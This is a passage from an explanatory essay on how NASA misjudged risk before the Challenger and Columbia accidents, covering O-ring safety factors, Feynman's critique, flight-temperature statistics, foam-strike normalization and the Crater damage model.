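| 0.125 | 0.038, field joint on 51-C | 3.3 |
| 0.125 | 0.053, field joint on STS-2 | 2.4 |
| 0.125 | 0.070, later calculated maximum | 1.8 |
| 0.125 | 0.090, earlier calculated maximum | 1.4 |
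| 0.095 | 0.090, earlier calculated maximum | 1.06 |
| 0.125 | 0.171, nozzle joint on 51-B | 0.7 |

A factor of three fits the comparison with 51-C, the cold flight that everyone was discussing that night. 51-C had the worst blow-by, but STS-2 had the deepest erosion in a field joint. Mulloy used the STS-2 figure when Robert Hotz, a member of the Commission, asked him to quantify his "wide margin". He answered that the rings could withstand 0.125 inch of erosion and had lost at most 0.053 inch, "a factor of two and a half".

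Keel objected that the flight reviews had relied on a much smaller margin. Their charts had compared a worst case of 0.090 inch of erosion with a ring that sealed after losing 0.095 inch. "So that's a five percent margin, roughly," he said, and Mulloy agreed that it was, measured against the predicted maximum.

Both men calculated correctly, but Keel's choice of denominator was closer to normal engineering practice, because the worst erosion measured so far may be less than the worst that should be expected. Thiokol had calculated that a jet of gas could burn away 0.090 inch of the O-ring. Dividing even the better test result by that figure gives a safety factor of only 1.4, less than the 1.5 that the steel case had demonstrated in 1977.

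Then a nozzle O-ring on 51-B eroded to a depth of 0.171 inch. By then a newer calculation had lowered the predicted maximum to 0.070 inch, so the actual erosion was 2.4 times the prediction. The charts for the Level I review on 2 July 1985 omitted this discrepancy. The erosion was also deeper than any cut that Thiokol had shown a ring could survive, and this ring had failed to seal.

Mulloy testified that the calculated maximum applied to a ring that sealed. The one on 51-B never had, he said, so gas kept flowing past it to fill the space behind and burned it for longer. This reasonably explains why the damage exceeded the calculated maximum, but it means that the margin existed only if the ring sealed, and the reviewers needed to know whether it would.

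In its August 1985 briefing at headquarters, Thiokol recommended further tests with hot and cold gas "for establishing margins of safety for eroded O-rings". Its managers were less cautious five months later, when the company called the margin substantial.

### Feynman's cracked bridge

Officials had concluded that the O-rings had a safety factor of three. As Feynman understood the claim, gas had eroded a ring on 51-C to a depth of one-third of its radius, and in tests a ring failed only when cut to a depth of one radius. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, published as Appendix F of the Commission's report, he criticized this way of calculating a safety factor.

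Feynman compared this with a bridge built to carry three times its expected load without its beams permanently bending, cracking or breaking. If the ordinary load then cracks a beam a third of the way through, the engineers cannot claim that the intact two thirds gives the beam a safety factor of three. In Feynman's words, "There was no safety factor at all", because the design required that no beam crack under that load.

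Feynman's bridge example shows what is wrong with the calculation, however failure is defined. A manager could object that the O-rings had already failed only if failure means the first sign of damage, and that most of them had some strength left if it means losing the seal. But a crack in a bridge under normal load means that the engineers were mistaken about the load or the beam, and they cannot judge from its depth how mistaken they were. Until they know why it appeared, they have no reason to assume that the next crack won't be deeper.

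Feynman made the same point with his comparison to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot "is little comfort for the next". Erosion and blow-by varied from flight to flight and from joint to joint, and nobody could fully explain why. Feynman asked why the damage could not, under the wrong conditions, be bad enough to destroy the vehicle. The comparison is a little loose because the odds in Russian roulette are known. Nobody knew the odds for a joint, which made the O-ring case worse.

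### The erosion formula

Officials did have something more than past flights to rely on, because they had a mathematical model of erosion. Feynman examined how its builders had put it together. They assumed that a stream of hot gas struck the rubber, and they calculated the heat at the point where the gas came to a stop against the surface. He thought this part was reasonable physics. To get from heat to lost rubber, they assumed that the depth depended only on that heat, and took the form of the relationship from data on a similar material. Those data seemed to fall along a straight line on a logarithmic plot, which means that one quantity varies as a power of the other:

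erosion depth ∝ (heat)^0.58

The exponent, 0.58, gave the best fit to the data. If the formula is right, doubling the heat makes the erosion only about 1.5 times as deep, and tripling the erosion takes six to seven times the heat. Anyone who trusted the formula could easily have thought that erosion three times as deep was a remote possibility.

But some points lay at twice the fitted value and others at half, so Feynman concluded that, from this scatter alone, a ring could reasonably erode twice as much as predicted. Doubling the two calculated maxima gives 0.180 and 0.140 inch, both deeper than the 0.125-inch cut. This probably exaggerates the danger somewhat, because Thiokol described its 0.090-inch figure as conservative and may already have allowed for some of the scatter. Even so, a 0.005-inch difference between a calculated worst case and a successful test meant very little when the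 formula could be off by a factor of two.

The strength of the gas jet depended on the holes in the putty, which nobody could predict, and the other constants in the formula were also uncertain. Blow-by also showed that a ring might fail with little or no erosion, and no formula for erosion depth could predict such a failure. Feynman objected to people believing the formula's answer without asking how far off it might be, not to fitting a curve to data.

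NASA's estimates of the Shuttle's overall reliability neglected uncertainty in the same way. Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing the vehicle at roughly 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of earlier solid rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman guessed a failure rate of 1 in 50 for mature designs and somewhat better than 1 in 100 with special care. The Shuttle carried two solid rockets on each flight.

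NASA rejected such comparisons, saying that crewed flights relied on engineering judgment instead of numerical probabilities. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, NASA's former head of reliability, as saying "Statistics don't count for anything". Yet Feynman noticed that NASA appealed to history in its own document, justifying the approach by the high success rate of earlier crewed missions. He also asked why, if judgment was to replace statistics, management's judgment differed so much from the engineers'.

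### Cracks in the main engines

Feynman wanted to know whether the booster was a special case, so he looked at the Shuttle's three main engines, which had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight. He thought the engineering was generally good and that people took faults seriously. But he found that the rules for approving engine parts were weakening in much the same way.

His clearest example was the turbine blades in the high-pressure fuel pump. NASA had originally adopted a rule from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. Two sample engines each had to run without failure for twice as long as the engine NASA wanted to approve. Because mechanics replaced engine parts so often, NASA began applying the rule to parts instead of whole engines. Then inspectors found cracks in the blades. The FAA counted a cracked blade as a failure, which added some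 safety because a blade usually keeps running for a time after a crack starts.

The engineers measured running time in equivalent seconds at full power, and the earliest cracks had appeared at 1,375. The new rule let the blades run for the full 1,375 seconds, whereas halving that figure would have given a limit of about 690. The rule's defenders pointed out that one pump had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks. Half of that is 1,900, so a limit of 1,375 looked cautious.

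Feynman thought NASA had fooled itself. The pump it cited was a single lucky example, because two others that had run for at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. The rule now allowed a part to run for as long as the sample had, which removed the factor of two. The 1,375-second limit was the time at which a crack had been found, but the last clean inspection had been at 1,100 seconds, so the crack could have started any time in between. Some later tests did find cracks at 1,150 seconds. Challenger was due to fly with an engine that would be very close to the limit by the end of the flight.

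The last step was to count only a completely broken blade as a failure. By that definition no engine had ever failed, and cracks became a maintenance matter. The argument was that inspectors would replace cracked blades between flights, and a new crack would not have time to break a blade in one mission. Feynman admitted, "This may in fact be true." Three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with a few cracked blades, and no blade had broken. But he doubted that three engines were enough to show that cracks always grew slowly.

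Feynman also used the engines to show how to estimate risk roughly. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half and three in the second. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine ran for about 500 seconds on a mission, so he put the risk at one failure in 500 flights per engine, before adding the problems that engineers knew about and had not solved. Engineers at Marshall estimated 1 in 300. The manufacturer, Rocketdyne, estimated 1 in 10,000, and NASA's management again claimed 1 in 100,000.

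### When engineers can accept known damage

The bridge example does not settle whether cracked blades could safely fly, because engineers are sometimes right to let damaged parts fly. According to Feynman, the FAA was considering rules that would count the time between a crack's first appearance and the final fracture as usable life, but only if engineers analyzed the crack's growth carefully with known models, stayed within a known range of experience and tested the materials thoroughly. He said that the main engines met none of these conditions.

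The boosters' steel cases came much closer, since cracks in them grew slowly and inspectors could find them between flights. The turbine blades were in between, since inspectors could at least look for cracks after each flight.

The O-rings appear to have met none of the conditions for claiming a safety factor. The growth of the damage was poorly understood. The formula for predicting it could be wrong by a factor of two for a ring that had sealed, and it did not apply to a ring that had not. The Commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol fully understood how the joint sealed. Damage to a ring on 51-B went far past the calculated maximum, so that maximum did not work as a limit.

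Inspection also could not catch the erosion in time. A crack in a booster case grows over many flights, but a ring eroded in the first moments after ignition, so nobody could find a shallow burn and replace the ring before the burn got deeper. The leak check tested the ring only on the ground. A damaged structure can be safe if another part carries the load when one fails, but NASA had decided in 1982 that it could not count on the second ring as a backup. Challenger's joint was at 31°F, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight.

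Mulloy did have some reason for confidence. No primary O-ring in a recovered field joint had eroded by more than 0.053 inch, and most had not eroded at all. In warm weather these joints probably had some margin, though nobody had measured how much. But Challenger was to launch on a very cold morning.

### What the tests showed about cold

At the teleconference that night, Boisjoly explained his worry that cold would delay sealing. Thiokol believed that the second ring would seal if needed within 170 milliseconds of ignition. Its chances fell between 170 and 330 milliseconds and were slight after that. Boisjoly testified that the first 170 milliseconds were his "comfort basis" for flying under normal conditions. Cold hardened the rubber, thickened the grease and reduced the squeeze on the ring. He compared pushing a cold ring into the gap to shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

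The bench tests from the previous summer, in which cold rubber was slow to regain contact with the metal, supported him. But on their own they were too pessimistic. Even at 75 degrees the rubber lost contact for 2.4 seconds, yet many rings sealed in flight at that temperature or below. One likely reason is that on the bench the ring had only its own springiness to close the gap, while in a motor the gas also pushed it into place.

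Mulloy relied on two tests that included gas pressure. Testers had applied unheated gas to a full-scale ring at 30 degrees, raising the pressure to 900 psi in 600 milliseconds, and the ring sealed. He took this to mean that a cold ring would seal before the joint opened. Sally Ride asked whether the test had used an actual joint, and he said it had not. Thiokol had tested how cold rings followed moving metal without gas pressure, and how they sealed under gas pressure outside a real joint, but neither test reproduced what happened at ignition.

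Ground firings of full-scale motors also offered some reassurance, as the Commission's list includes firings at 40, 45 and 49 degrees without O-ring damage. But those motors had hand-packed putty, which protected the joints better than the putty in flight motors did.

### What the flights showed about cold

The flight record was harder to interpret then than it looks now. The Commission wrote that managers at the teleconference compared temperatures only for flights with O-ring damage. Those temperatures ranged from 53 to 75 degrees, with no obvious pattern. The coldest flight, 51-C, had damage to two primary rings in field joints, and so did 61-A, one of the warmest. Someone on the call cited 61-A to dispute Boisjoly's argument.

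The pattern is much clearer when the undamaged flights are included. For each of the 23 flights before the Challenger accident whose boosters NASA recovered, Simonoff (1999) lists how many of the six primary O-rings in the field joints were damaged. His figures are grouped by temperature below.

| Joint temperature (°F) | Flights | Flights with damage | Damaged rings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53–63 | 4 | 4 | 5 of 24 |
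| 66–70 | 10 | 2 | 2 of 60 |
| 72–81 | 9 | 1 | 2 of 54 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 250. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the Commission chose the 65-degree cutoff after seeing the results. Four flights were also too few to support the Commission's statement that damage became almost certain below 65 degrees. But a manager who had seen this table would have had good reason to worry about launching at 31 degrees.

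Simonoff's damage counts match the Commission's list, but the two sources give different temperatures for two warm flights without damage. *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data*, a set of worked statistical examples, reports that two textbooks used different counts and that only one set agreed with the original sources. Retellings also disagree about who left out the undamaged flights. The *Case study* in an online statistics course says the engineers showed a plot without them. The Commission attributed the comparison without those flights to managers, and the plots that textbooks usually print are the ones it published after the accident.

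### Extending the pattern to 31 degrees

Statisticians usually analyze counts like these with logistic regression, which relates the odds of an event to some other quantity. Here p is the chance of damage to any one ring and T is the joint temperature in degrees Fahrenheit. For Simonoff's figures the best fit is approximately:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = 5.08 − 0.116 T

Each degree of cooling raises the odds of damage by about 12 percent. The equation gives each ring about a 3 percent chance of damage at 75 degrees, 26 percent at 53 and 82 percent at 31. At 31 degrees, five of the six rings would probably be damaged.

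Many flights had survived O-ring damage. In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley estimated that at 31 degrees there was at least a 13 percent chance of a catastrophic failure in a field joint. Waiting until the joint warmed to 60 degrees would have reduced this to about 2 percent, which was still 2,000 times the risk that NASA's management claimed for the whole vehicle.

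Their analysis used only flights from before the accident, so in principle somebody could have done it on 27 January. A National Academies committee that reviewed NASA's methods after the accident also used the earlier O-ring flights as a worked example of trend analysis and risk assessment.

Michael Lavine, another statistician, objected to the extrapolation. The coldest joint in the data was at 53 degrees, and the flights provide no evidence of how the curve behaves 22 degrees below that. A different curve could fit the flights about as well and give a very different answer at 31 degrees. Even if the logistic form is right, the estimate is uncertain. In an online analysis, Jackson predicted damage to about four rings on Challenger, with intervals from one ring to all six. He used 36 degrees, which was the temperature of the air, not the joint.

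Lavine's objection is a good reason to distrust the 13 percent as a precise figure, but it does not strengthen the case for launching. Anyone who rejects the regression because no Shuttle had flown at 31 degrees must also reject the factor of three, since that calculation used erosion from a flight at 53 degrees. The bench tests also gave a physical reason to expect colder rings to perform worse.

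### Tufte and the engineers

In *Visual Explanations*, Edward Tufte, a writer on the display of data, blamed the Thiokol engineers for failing to make this pattern visible. He wrote that they had the right theory but that none of their 13 charts properly linked temperature to damage, which he called an "overriding intellectual failure". He claimed that nobody would have dared to launch if the engineers had plotted damage against temperature for every flight. Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) quote his argument at length to dispute it.

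Boisjoly is one of the authors, so in the reply he is partly defending his own conduct. He and his colleagues argue that the engineers did not know the temperatures of all the earlier launches and had tried to get them. They also say Tufte plotted the wrong thing, a general measure of damage that gave heavy weight to erosion, while the engineers were afraid of blow-by. His chart also put ring temperatures and air temperatures on one axis, though the two could differ widely. When 51-C launched, the air was at 64 degrees, but Thiokol calculated that the rings were at 53.

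In the Commission's list, gas got past a primary ring in a field joint on only two flights, 51-C at 53°F and 61-A at 75°F. A plot of blow-by against temperature for every flight would have shown one case at each end of the range and none in between, which would have looked like evidence that temperature didn't matter. Boisjoly's argument depended on how bad the blow-by was. On 51-C, blackened grease covered 110 degrees of the joint's circumference on one booster and 80 degrees on the other, while on 61-A there was less soot and it was not as dark. He showed the managers photographs of this.

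Tufte is right that a plot of all field-joint damage would have made a better case than the charts Thiokol used. The damage records existed, and the Commission had assembled the temperatures within months. But his claim that such a chart would have stopped the launch is speculation. Managers who accepted a safety factor of three based on one comparison could also have dismissed a trend that depended on four flights.

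The engineers advised against launching with the rings below 53 degrees because that was the coldest the rings had flown. Boisjoly admitted that he could not put numbers on his concern, and the flight record was the only basis the engineers had for a limit. A full plot would have exposed the weakness of that limit, because the flight that set it, 51-C, had the worst blow-by of any field joint. By Feynman's reasoning, 51-C's safe return was no evidence that 53 degrees was safe.

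## How foam strikes came to be accepted, and the analysis made during Columbia's last flight

On the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers could cite 53 degrees as the lowest temperature at which a booster joint had flown. The Shuttle program never set a similar limit for foam. The rule against shedding debris stayed in force, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that no mission had met the program's requirements on debris impacts.

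Debris damaged Columbia on its first flight, in April 1981. Workers had to replace more than 300 tiles, and engineers said they would have had trouble clearing the orbiter to fly if they had expected so much debris. Five years later Arnold Aldrich, the program manager, cited foam to the Rogers Commission as an example of how well the program managed risk. Pieces up to a foot long had come off four or five tanks and significantly damaged one orbiter. The program confirmed the cause with an onboard camera and then discussed with Rockwell, the orbiter's builder, what damage workers could acceptably repair, although the requirement had allowed no such damage.

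The tanks kept losing foam. NASA had pictures of the tank from 79 of the 113 shuttle missions, and foam loss is visible on 65 of them. For the other 48 missions, the Board inferred it from marks on the tiles. Orbiters returned with an average of 143 marks, 31 of them more than an inch across. Ice, launch-pad hardware and runway debris made some of these, but the Board concluded that foam was probably responsible for most.

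### Seven losses from the bipod ramp

Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp. The Board listed every known case.

| Flight | Foam missing from the ramp area (inches) | What NASA did about it |
|---|---|---|
| STS-7, June 1983 | 19 × 12 | In-Flight Anomaly, closed after tile repairs |
| STS-32R, January 1990 | Part of a divot up to 28 across | In-Flight Anomaly, closed with voids in the foam as the suspected cause |
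| STS-50, June 1992 | 26 × 10 | Two In-Flight Anomalies, closed with different labels |
| STS-52, October 1992 | 8 × 4 | Nothing; nobody noticed until 2003 |
| STS-62, March 1994 | 3 × 1 | Nothing; nobody noticed until 2003 |
| STS-112, October 2002 | 12 × 5 × 4 | An "action", with no In-Flight Anomaly |
| STS-107, January 2003 | About 20 × 10 × 6 | In-Flight Anomaly, after the accident |

The first case, on STS-7, set a pattern. After the flight, the orbiter's managers reported the anomaly resolved because workers had repaired the tiles. The paperwork contained no record of any attempt to stop the foam from coming off.

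After STS-32R, engineers tried to fix the foam. They suspected that gas trapped in pockets under it had expanded and forced it off, so they poked small vent holes in the foam nearby. Two and a half years later, STS-50 lost a piece more than two feet long, and inspectors found a gouge 9 inches long in the tiles, the largest area of tile damage in the program's history. The Board's experiments suggested that other mechanisms might be at work. When investigators cut open ramps on tanks that had not yet flown, they found previously unknown flaws inside. Tanks still shed foam after flights resumed in 2005.

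Two offices closed the STS-50 anomaly in incompatible ways. An office in Houston that studied how the Shuttle's parts affected one another called the damage an "accepted flight risk", while the external tank project at Marshall decided that foam loss was not a safety issue. NASA defined an accepted risk as a known threat that the program could not completely eliminate and did not expect to recur, and used "no safety-of-flight issue" to mean that there was no threat. Foam loss fit neither definition, because engineers did not fully understand it and it happened on most flights.

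The left ramp lost foam on seven of the 72 missions the Board could judge, or about 10 percent. If it failed as often on the other 41 flights, it shed foam about four more times without anyone seeing it. The right ramp, which a liquid oxygen pipe partly shields, kept its foam on all 66 flights with usable pictures. Columbia's losses were easier to see because it had carried a camera aimed at the tank since before the Challenger accident, and most of the other orbiters had not. This is why five of the seven known losses were on Columbia, a pattern that at first looked like a trend NASA should have spotted.

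The foam losses on STS-52 and STS-62 were visible in the pictures, but nobody examined the film closely enough to notice them until the Board asked NASA to look again. The Washington Times (2003) reported that Sean O'Keefe, the head of NASA, had put the number of known bipod strikes at four a week before investigators announced seven. Steven Wallace, a member of the Board, told reporters that NASA had "built a history during which there had never been any catastrophic consequence".

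### From a danger to a repair job

Debris from another source came close to destroying Atlantis in December 1988, when it struck the orbiter's tiles about 85 seconds after the launch of STS-27R. The next day Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the robot arm. The commander, Hoot Gibson, later said that the orbiter "looked like it had been blasted by a shotgun". Inspectors counted 707 marks after landing, 298 of them more than an inch across. One tile had come off, exposing the metal skin to the heat of re-entry. The gap happened to be over a thick aluminum plate that covered an antenna, and Gibson told the Board that without the plate the skin might have burned through.

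The debris on STS-27R was probably insulation from the nose of a booster. NASA was switching to an improved material, a reasonable fix for that source, and closed the problem before the next flight. The investigating team had also recommended looking for design changes that would eliminate debris or limit the damage it did. The team observed that the program's attention to tile damage depended on how bad the latest damage was, and that better records would make trends easier to follow. The Board found that NASA did not improve its monitoring.

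Over the next few years, managers increasingly treated foam as a matter of "turnaround", the work of getting an orbiter ready to fly again. The exact origin of that label is unclear, because the Board's list of events dates it to STS-35, in December 1990, but its text mentions a review for STS-36, which flew earlier that year. In March 1992, STS-45 became the first mission to launch with a foam anomaly from the previous flight still open. By 1993, reviewers were closing foam anomalies on the grounds that the debris was "in-family" or within the experience base. As with the O-rings, each strike the orbiter survived added to the range of strikes that counted as normal.

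STS-45 also provided evidence that debris could damage the carbon panels on the wings, which engineers generally considered very tough. After landing, inspectors found two gouges in a panel on the right wing, the larger one 1.9 by 1.6 inches. NASA closed the anomaly as unexplained but "most likely orbital debris". The safety office was still worried two days before the next launch. Laboratory tests later found steel, aluminum and titanium in the gouges, so foam probably did not cause them, but nobody identified the source.

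The foam problem got serious attention after STS-87, in November 1997. Columbia came back with 308 marks, 109 of them larger than an inch, which was well outside what NASA had seen on 71 similar flights. The tank's manufacturer had changed the gas that makes the foam expand in order to use fewer chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Popcorn-sized pieces were coming off two panels on the tank earlier in the climb than usual. The change did not affect the bipod ramps, which workers sprayed by hand with the old formula.

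NASA tested remedies on nine flights, and the tank shed foam on all nine. After a tenth flight, managers closed the anomaly because the loss had fallen to an "acceptable level". The Board pointed out that this was the level the program had seen all along. Managers had treated the problem as fixed even though the foam loss still violated the requirement.

### An earlier estimate of the risk

NASA had better information about the danger than the label "turnaround issue" suggests. In 1990 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell of Stanford University and Paul Fischbeck estimated the chance that tile failure would destroy an orbiter. They broke the accident into steps. A tile first had to come loose, because debris hit it or workers had bonded it badly. Neighboring tiles might then come off too. Depending on the size of the bare patch, heat might burn through the skin and might then disable something the orbiter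 needed to survive.

According to the Board, a study of the shuttle's tiles estimated the combined chance of losing an orbiter to tile failure at about 1 in 1,000 per mission. Debris accounted for roughly 40 percent of that, or about 1 in 2,500. About 15 percent of the tiled area carried 85 percent of the risk, so NASA could see which tiles most needed protection. The data were limited and the model used simplifying assumptions, so the true risk could have been much higher or lower.

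Two years after the study, NASA wrote to the two researchers praising its importance, but the Board thought the agency never made full use of it. NASA did install at least 772 tougher tiles, with six to 20 times the impact resistance, near the engines and on the upper body flap. These tiles conducted too much heat to replace those on the larger surfaces. The study covered only tiles, so even if NASA had followed it closely, the risk to the carbon panels would have remained unexamined.

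### STS-112 and the reasons for flying again

On 7 October 2002, 33 seconds after Atlantis launched on STS-112, cameras recorded an object falling from the tank. It hit the ring that attached one of the boosters to the tank and left a dent 4 inches wide and 3 inches deep in the ring's insulation. The crew's photographs showed that a corner of the left bipod ramp, about 240 cubic inches of foam, was missing.

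The analysts who reviewed launch film recommended classifying this foam loss as an In-Flight Anomaly, as NASA had done with every earlier bipod loss it had noticed. The Program Requirements Control Board, a panel of Shuttle managers, decided against it and instead assigned the tank project an "action" to find the cause and propose a fix. Ron Dittemore, the program manager, chaired the meeting, and Linda Ham, who would later run the Mission Management Team for Columbia, attended. The action was first due on 5 December, although the next mission, STS-113, was to fly on 10 November. The due date then slipped until after the planned return of STS-107, so both missions were scheduled to fly before the tank project had to explain the foam loss.

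The accident investigators thought managers had grown used to foam loss and were probably also influenced by a deadline for launching Node 2, a space station module. If the foam loss had been classified as an anomaly, it would have had to be resolved or explained before STS-113 could fly, whereas assigning an action did not delay anything.

Jerry Smelser, who managed the tank project, presented the case for flying STS-113 at its Flight Readiness Review on 31 October. His slides gave these reasons, among others:

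- The way workers finished the ramps had not changed since STS-54, nor had the design, process or equipment over the last 60 tanks.
- No orbiter had suffered "Safety of Flight" damage from foam in 112 flights, including three with known losses from a bipod ramp.
- The workers who made the ramps each had more than 20 years of experience.
- The chance of losing ramp foam was no higher or lower than on earlier flights.

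The claims that the design was unchanged were wrong, because NASA had altered the ramp beginning with the 76th tank. The statement about probability may have been true, but it gave no reason to fly, since the ramp had lost foam on the previous mission and nobody had done anything to prevent another loss. Experienced workers had also made the ramps that failed.

The argument from 112 flights was weak because most of those flights had not lost a large piece of ramp foam, so they provided little information about what such a piece could do. The relevant cases were the four losses known by then, including the one on STS-112. Even if each loss had carried a one-in-four chance of destroying the orbiter, there would have been about a one-in-three chance that all four flights ended safely.

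NASA's headquarters safety office estimated a 99 percent chance that the ramp foam would stay on. It counted only the 61 flights since the previous known loss, which left out three of the four known losses. It also treated the left and right ramps as equally likely to fail, though foam had never been seen to come off the right one. One loss in 122 ramps gives a failure rate of slightly under 1 percent, which is presumably where the 99 percent figure came from. Dividing the four known losses by the number of flights with usable pictures of the left ramp would have given nearly 6 percent, and including the two undetected losses would have raised that further. The Board called the calculation "a sleight-of-hand effort" to make the risk look small.

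At the review, Bryan O'Connor, NASA's associate administrator for safety, questioned the claim that foam had never been a safety issue. An engineering manager in Houston later recalled that the tank project had been "severely wire brushed" over it. The participants eventually agreed to call foam loss an "accepted risk". This description was more honest because it acknowledged a threat, but the tank flew unchanged and the program did not update its hazard report, which dated from the STS-50 foam loss.

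STS-113 lifted off at night, and no pictures show whether its ramp lost foam. The readiness documents for STS-107 do not mention the STS-112 loss, because program rules did not require discussion of open actions.

### What the film of Columbia's launch showed

The day after Columbia's launch, film analysts noticed that a large object had hit the left wing. They had never seen such a large piece of debris strike an orbiter so late in the climb. Three camera sites could have recorded the impact. One lost track of the Shuttle, another had a badly maintained lens and was out of focus, and the third showed only the top of the wing. The analysts knew the strike was serious enough to worry about, but they didn't know exactly where the debris had hit or what it had done.

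United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran Shuttle operations, classed the strike as "out-of-family". Under the rules, the engineers who studied it should have become a formal "Tiger Team" under the program's direction. Instead they worked as a Debris Assessment Team, which no senior manager led. By that Friday afternoon, before anyone had analyzed the strike, managers had decided the question could wait until after the holiday weekend, citing the toughness of the carbon panels and the late timing of the impact.

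Boeing's engineers worked through the weekend anyway. From the film they produced two estimates of the object's size, 20 × 20 × 2 inches and 20 × 16 × 6 inches. They calculated that it had hit at about 750 feet per second and at an angle of less than 20 degrees. The Board later found these estimates remarkably accurate.

Several people compared the strike on Columbia with the one on STS-112, and the two pieces of foam were described as similar in size in the engineering support room's log for the following Monday. Boeing's estimates for the Columbia piece were 800 and 1,920 cubic inches, roughly three to eight times the volume of the earlier piece. The STS-112 piece had also hit a booster, so that strike gave no evidence about the strength of a wing.

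### The Crater model

To estimate the damage, an engineer used Crater, an equation for how deeply a projectile will dig into a tile. Engineers had created the original version in 1966 to study tiny meteoroids hitting Apollo spacecraft and adapted it for Shuttle tiles between 1979 and 1985:

depth of hole ∝ L^0.45 × d^0.55 × (V − V\*)^(2/3)

Here L and d are the projectile's length and diameter, V is the part of its speed directed straight into the tile, and V\* is the value of V needed to break the tile's coating. The full equation also predicted deeper holes for denser projectiles and shallower holes for stronger or denser tiles. As with Thiokol's erosion formula, the exponents and constant were fitted to test results, so the equation was only as reliable as those tests.

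Those tests had used very small projectiles. The Board compared their range with the piece that hit Columbia:

| Quantity | Range that Crater covered | STS-107 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (cubic inches) | Up to 3 | 1,200 |
| Diameter (inches) | 0.4 to 2.0 | 6 |
| Density (pounds per cubic foot) | 1 to 3 | 2.4 |
| Speed (feet per second) | Up to 810 | About 700 |

The foam's density and speed were within the tested range, but its volume was 400 times that of the largest test piece, and the team thought at the time that it was 640 times. At the density in the table, the largest test piece would have weighed about 2 grams, while the piece that hit Columbia weighed about three quarters of a kilogram.

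Crater assumes that a projectile three times as thick as another of the same shape, density and speed will dig three times as deep. That may be roughly true for small pieces, but the tests had been on single tiles, and a piece 20 inches long could strike several at once. Nobody had tested larger pieces because nobody had believed they could hit the orbiter. The original debris requirement had thus shaped the model, even though the tank had been violating that requirement since the first flight.

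The engineer had formal training in Crater but had used it only twice before, and he had reservations about applying it to this strike. Boeing had just moved the work from Huntington Beach, California, to Houston, and he did not consult the more experienced analysts in California.

### Why the team discounted the result

Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile. Such a hole would have exposed the aluminum skin, which might have burned through during re-entry. The team rejected that conclusion for two reasons. In earlier tests, Crater had predicted deeper holes than the projectiles made, so engineers called it conservative. The equation also left out the dense lower layer of each tile, which is much stronger than the rest, so the team assumed that the foam had stopped there.

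Both points were true, and they would have been good reasons to discount a prediction about a small piece of ice. But the tests that showed Crater overestimating damage used projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches, so they did not show whether it would overestimate or underestimate the damage from a piece 400 times larger. The Board found that the team had no experimental or theoretical basis for assuming that the dense layer would stop the foam.

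For the carbon panels, the team used a similar equation, which engineers had calibrated in 1984 with cylinders of ice less than an inch thick. It predicted that debris would penetrate a panel, or at least its coating, if it hit at more than 15 degrees. The team considered 12 scenarios in which foam hit tiles and only one in which it hit a carbon panel, at 21 degrees. Foam is less dense than ice, so the team judged that it would not penetrate the panel even at that angle. Some members were uncomfortable with this reasoning, but the team did no further analysis of the panels and concentrated on the tiles.

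Lighter debris does less damage at a given size and speed, so the adjustment for density was in the right direction. But the team had no measurements showing how large the adjustment should be, or whether it still held for a much bigger object. In both cases, the only available models had predicted serious damage, and the engineers had relied on judgment to conclude that the damage would be harmless.

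### Three requests for pictures

The engineers knew that their analysis depended on where the foam had hit, and they wanted pictures of the wing from military telescopes or satellites. People working on the strike asked for help by three separate routes:

- On 17 January Bob Page, who led the film analysts, asked Wayne Hale, a Shuttle manager at Kennedy.
- On 21 January Bob White, a manager at United Space Alliance, asked Lambert Austin, who was in charge of systems integration at Johnson Space Center in Houston.
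- That same day Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the heat shield and co-leader of the assessment team, wrote to his managers in the engineering department, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

Hale and Austin both contacted the Defense Department, and on 22 January the military began working out how to photograph Columbia. Austin told Ham, who then called several managers to ask whether anyone had a "requirement" for the pictures. They said they did not. She never asked the team analyzing the strike. NASA canceled the request within 90 minutes of making it.

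Ham later said publicly that she had not known the team wanted pictures, which is plausible given how the requests had reached her. Rocha's request had gone through the engineering department, so Shuttle managers regarded it as something engineers would like to have rather than a mission need. But the Board faulted managers for caring more about who was asking than about whether the request made sense.

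The Debris Assessment Team then heard that it had to show a "mandatory need" for pictures of the orbiter, but its members could not say what that meant. They needed the pictures to find out how bad the damage was, yet had to show that it was bad before they could get them. The Board concluded that managers had reversed the usual rule by requiring engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe rather than that it was safe.

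Rocha drafted an e-mail calling the refusal "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)", but he showed it to a colleague instead of sending it because, he told investigators, he had not wanted to go over his managers' heads. The next day, Mission Control staff offered to pursue pictures through their own channels, but he declined because he did not think the program would support it. On 29 January a senior headquarters official accepted a new offer of military help on the condition that it did not interfere with other work, but no pictures resulted.

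According to notes that the Board obtained, Ham had said that even if the pictures showed something, "we couldn't do anything about it". Nobody had looked into a rescue before deciding that the pictures would be useless. After the accident, the Board asked NASA to test Ham's belief. NASA's engineers concluded that the crew could have stretched its supplies until 15 February and that workers could have had Atlantis ready to launch on 10 February without skipping any necessary tests. Columbia's crew would then have crossed to Atlantis by spacewalk. The engineers judged this challenging but feasible, though it depended on a flawless countdown and on confirming the damage within the first week. They considered a repair with metal scraps and a bag of ice much riskier.

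### What the managers heard

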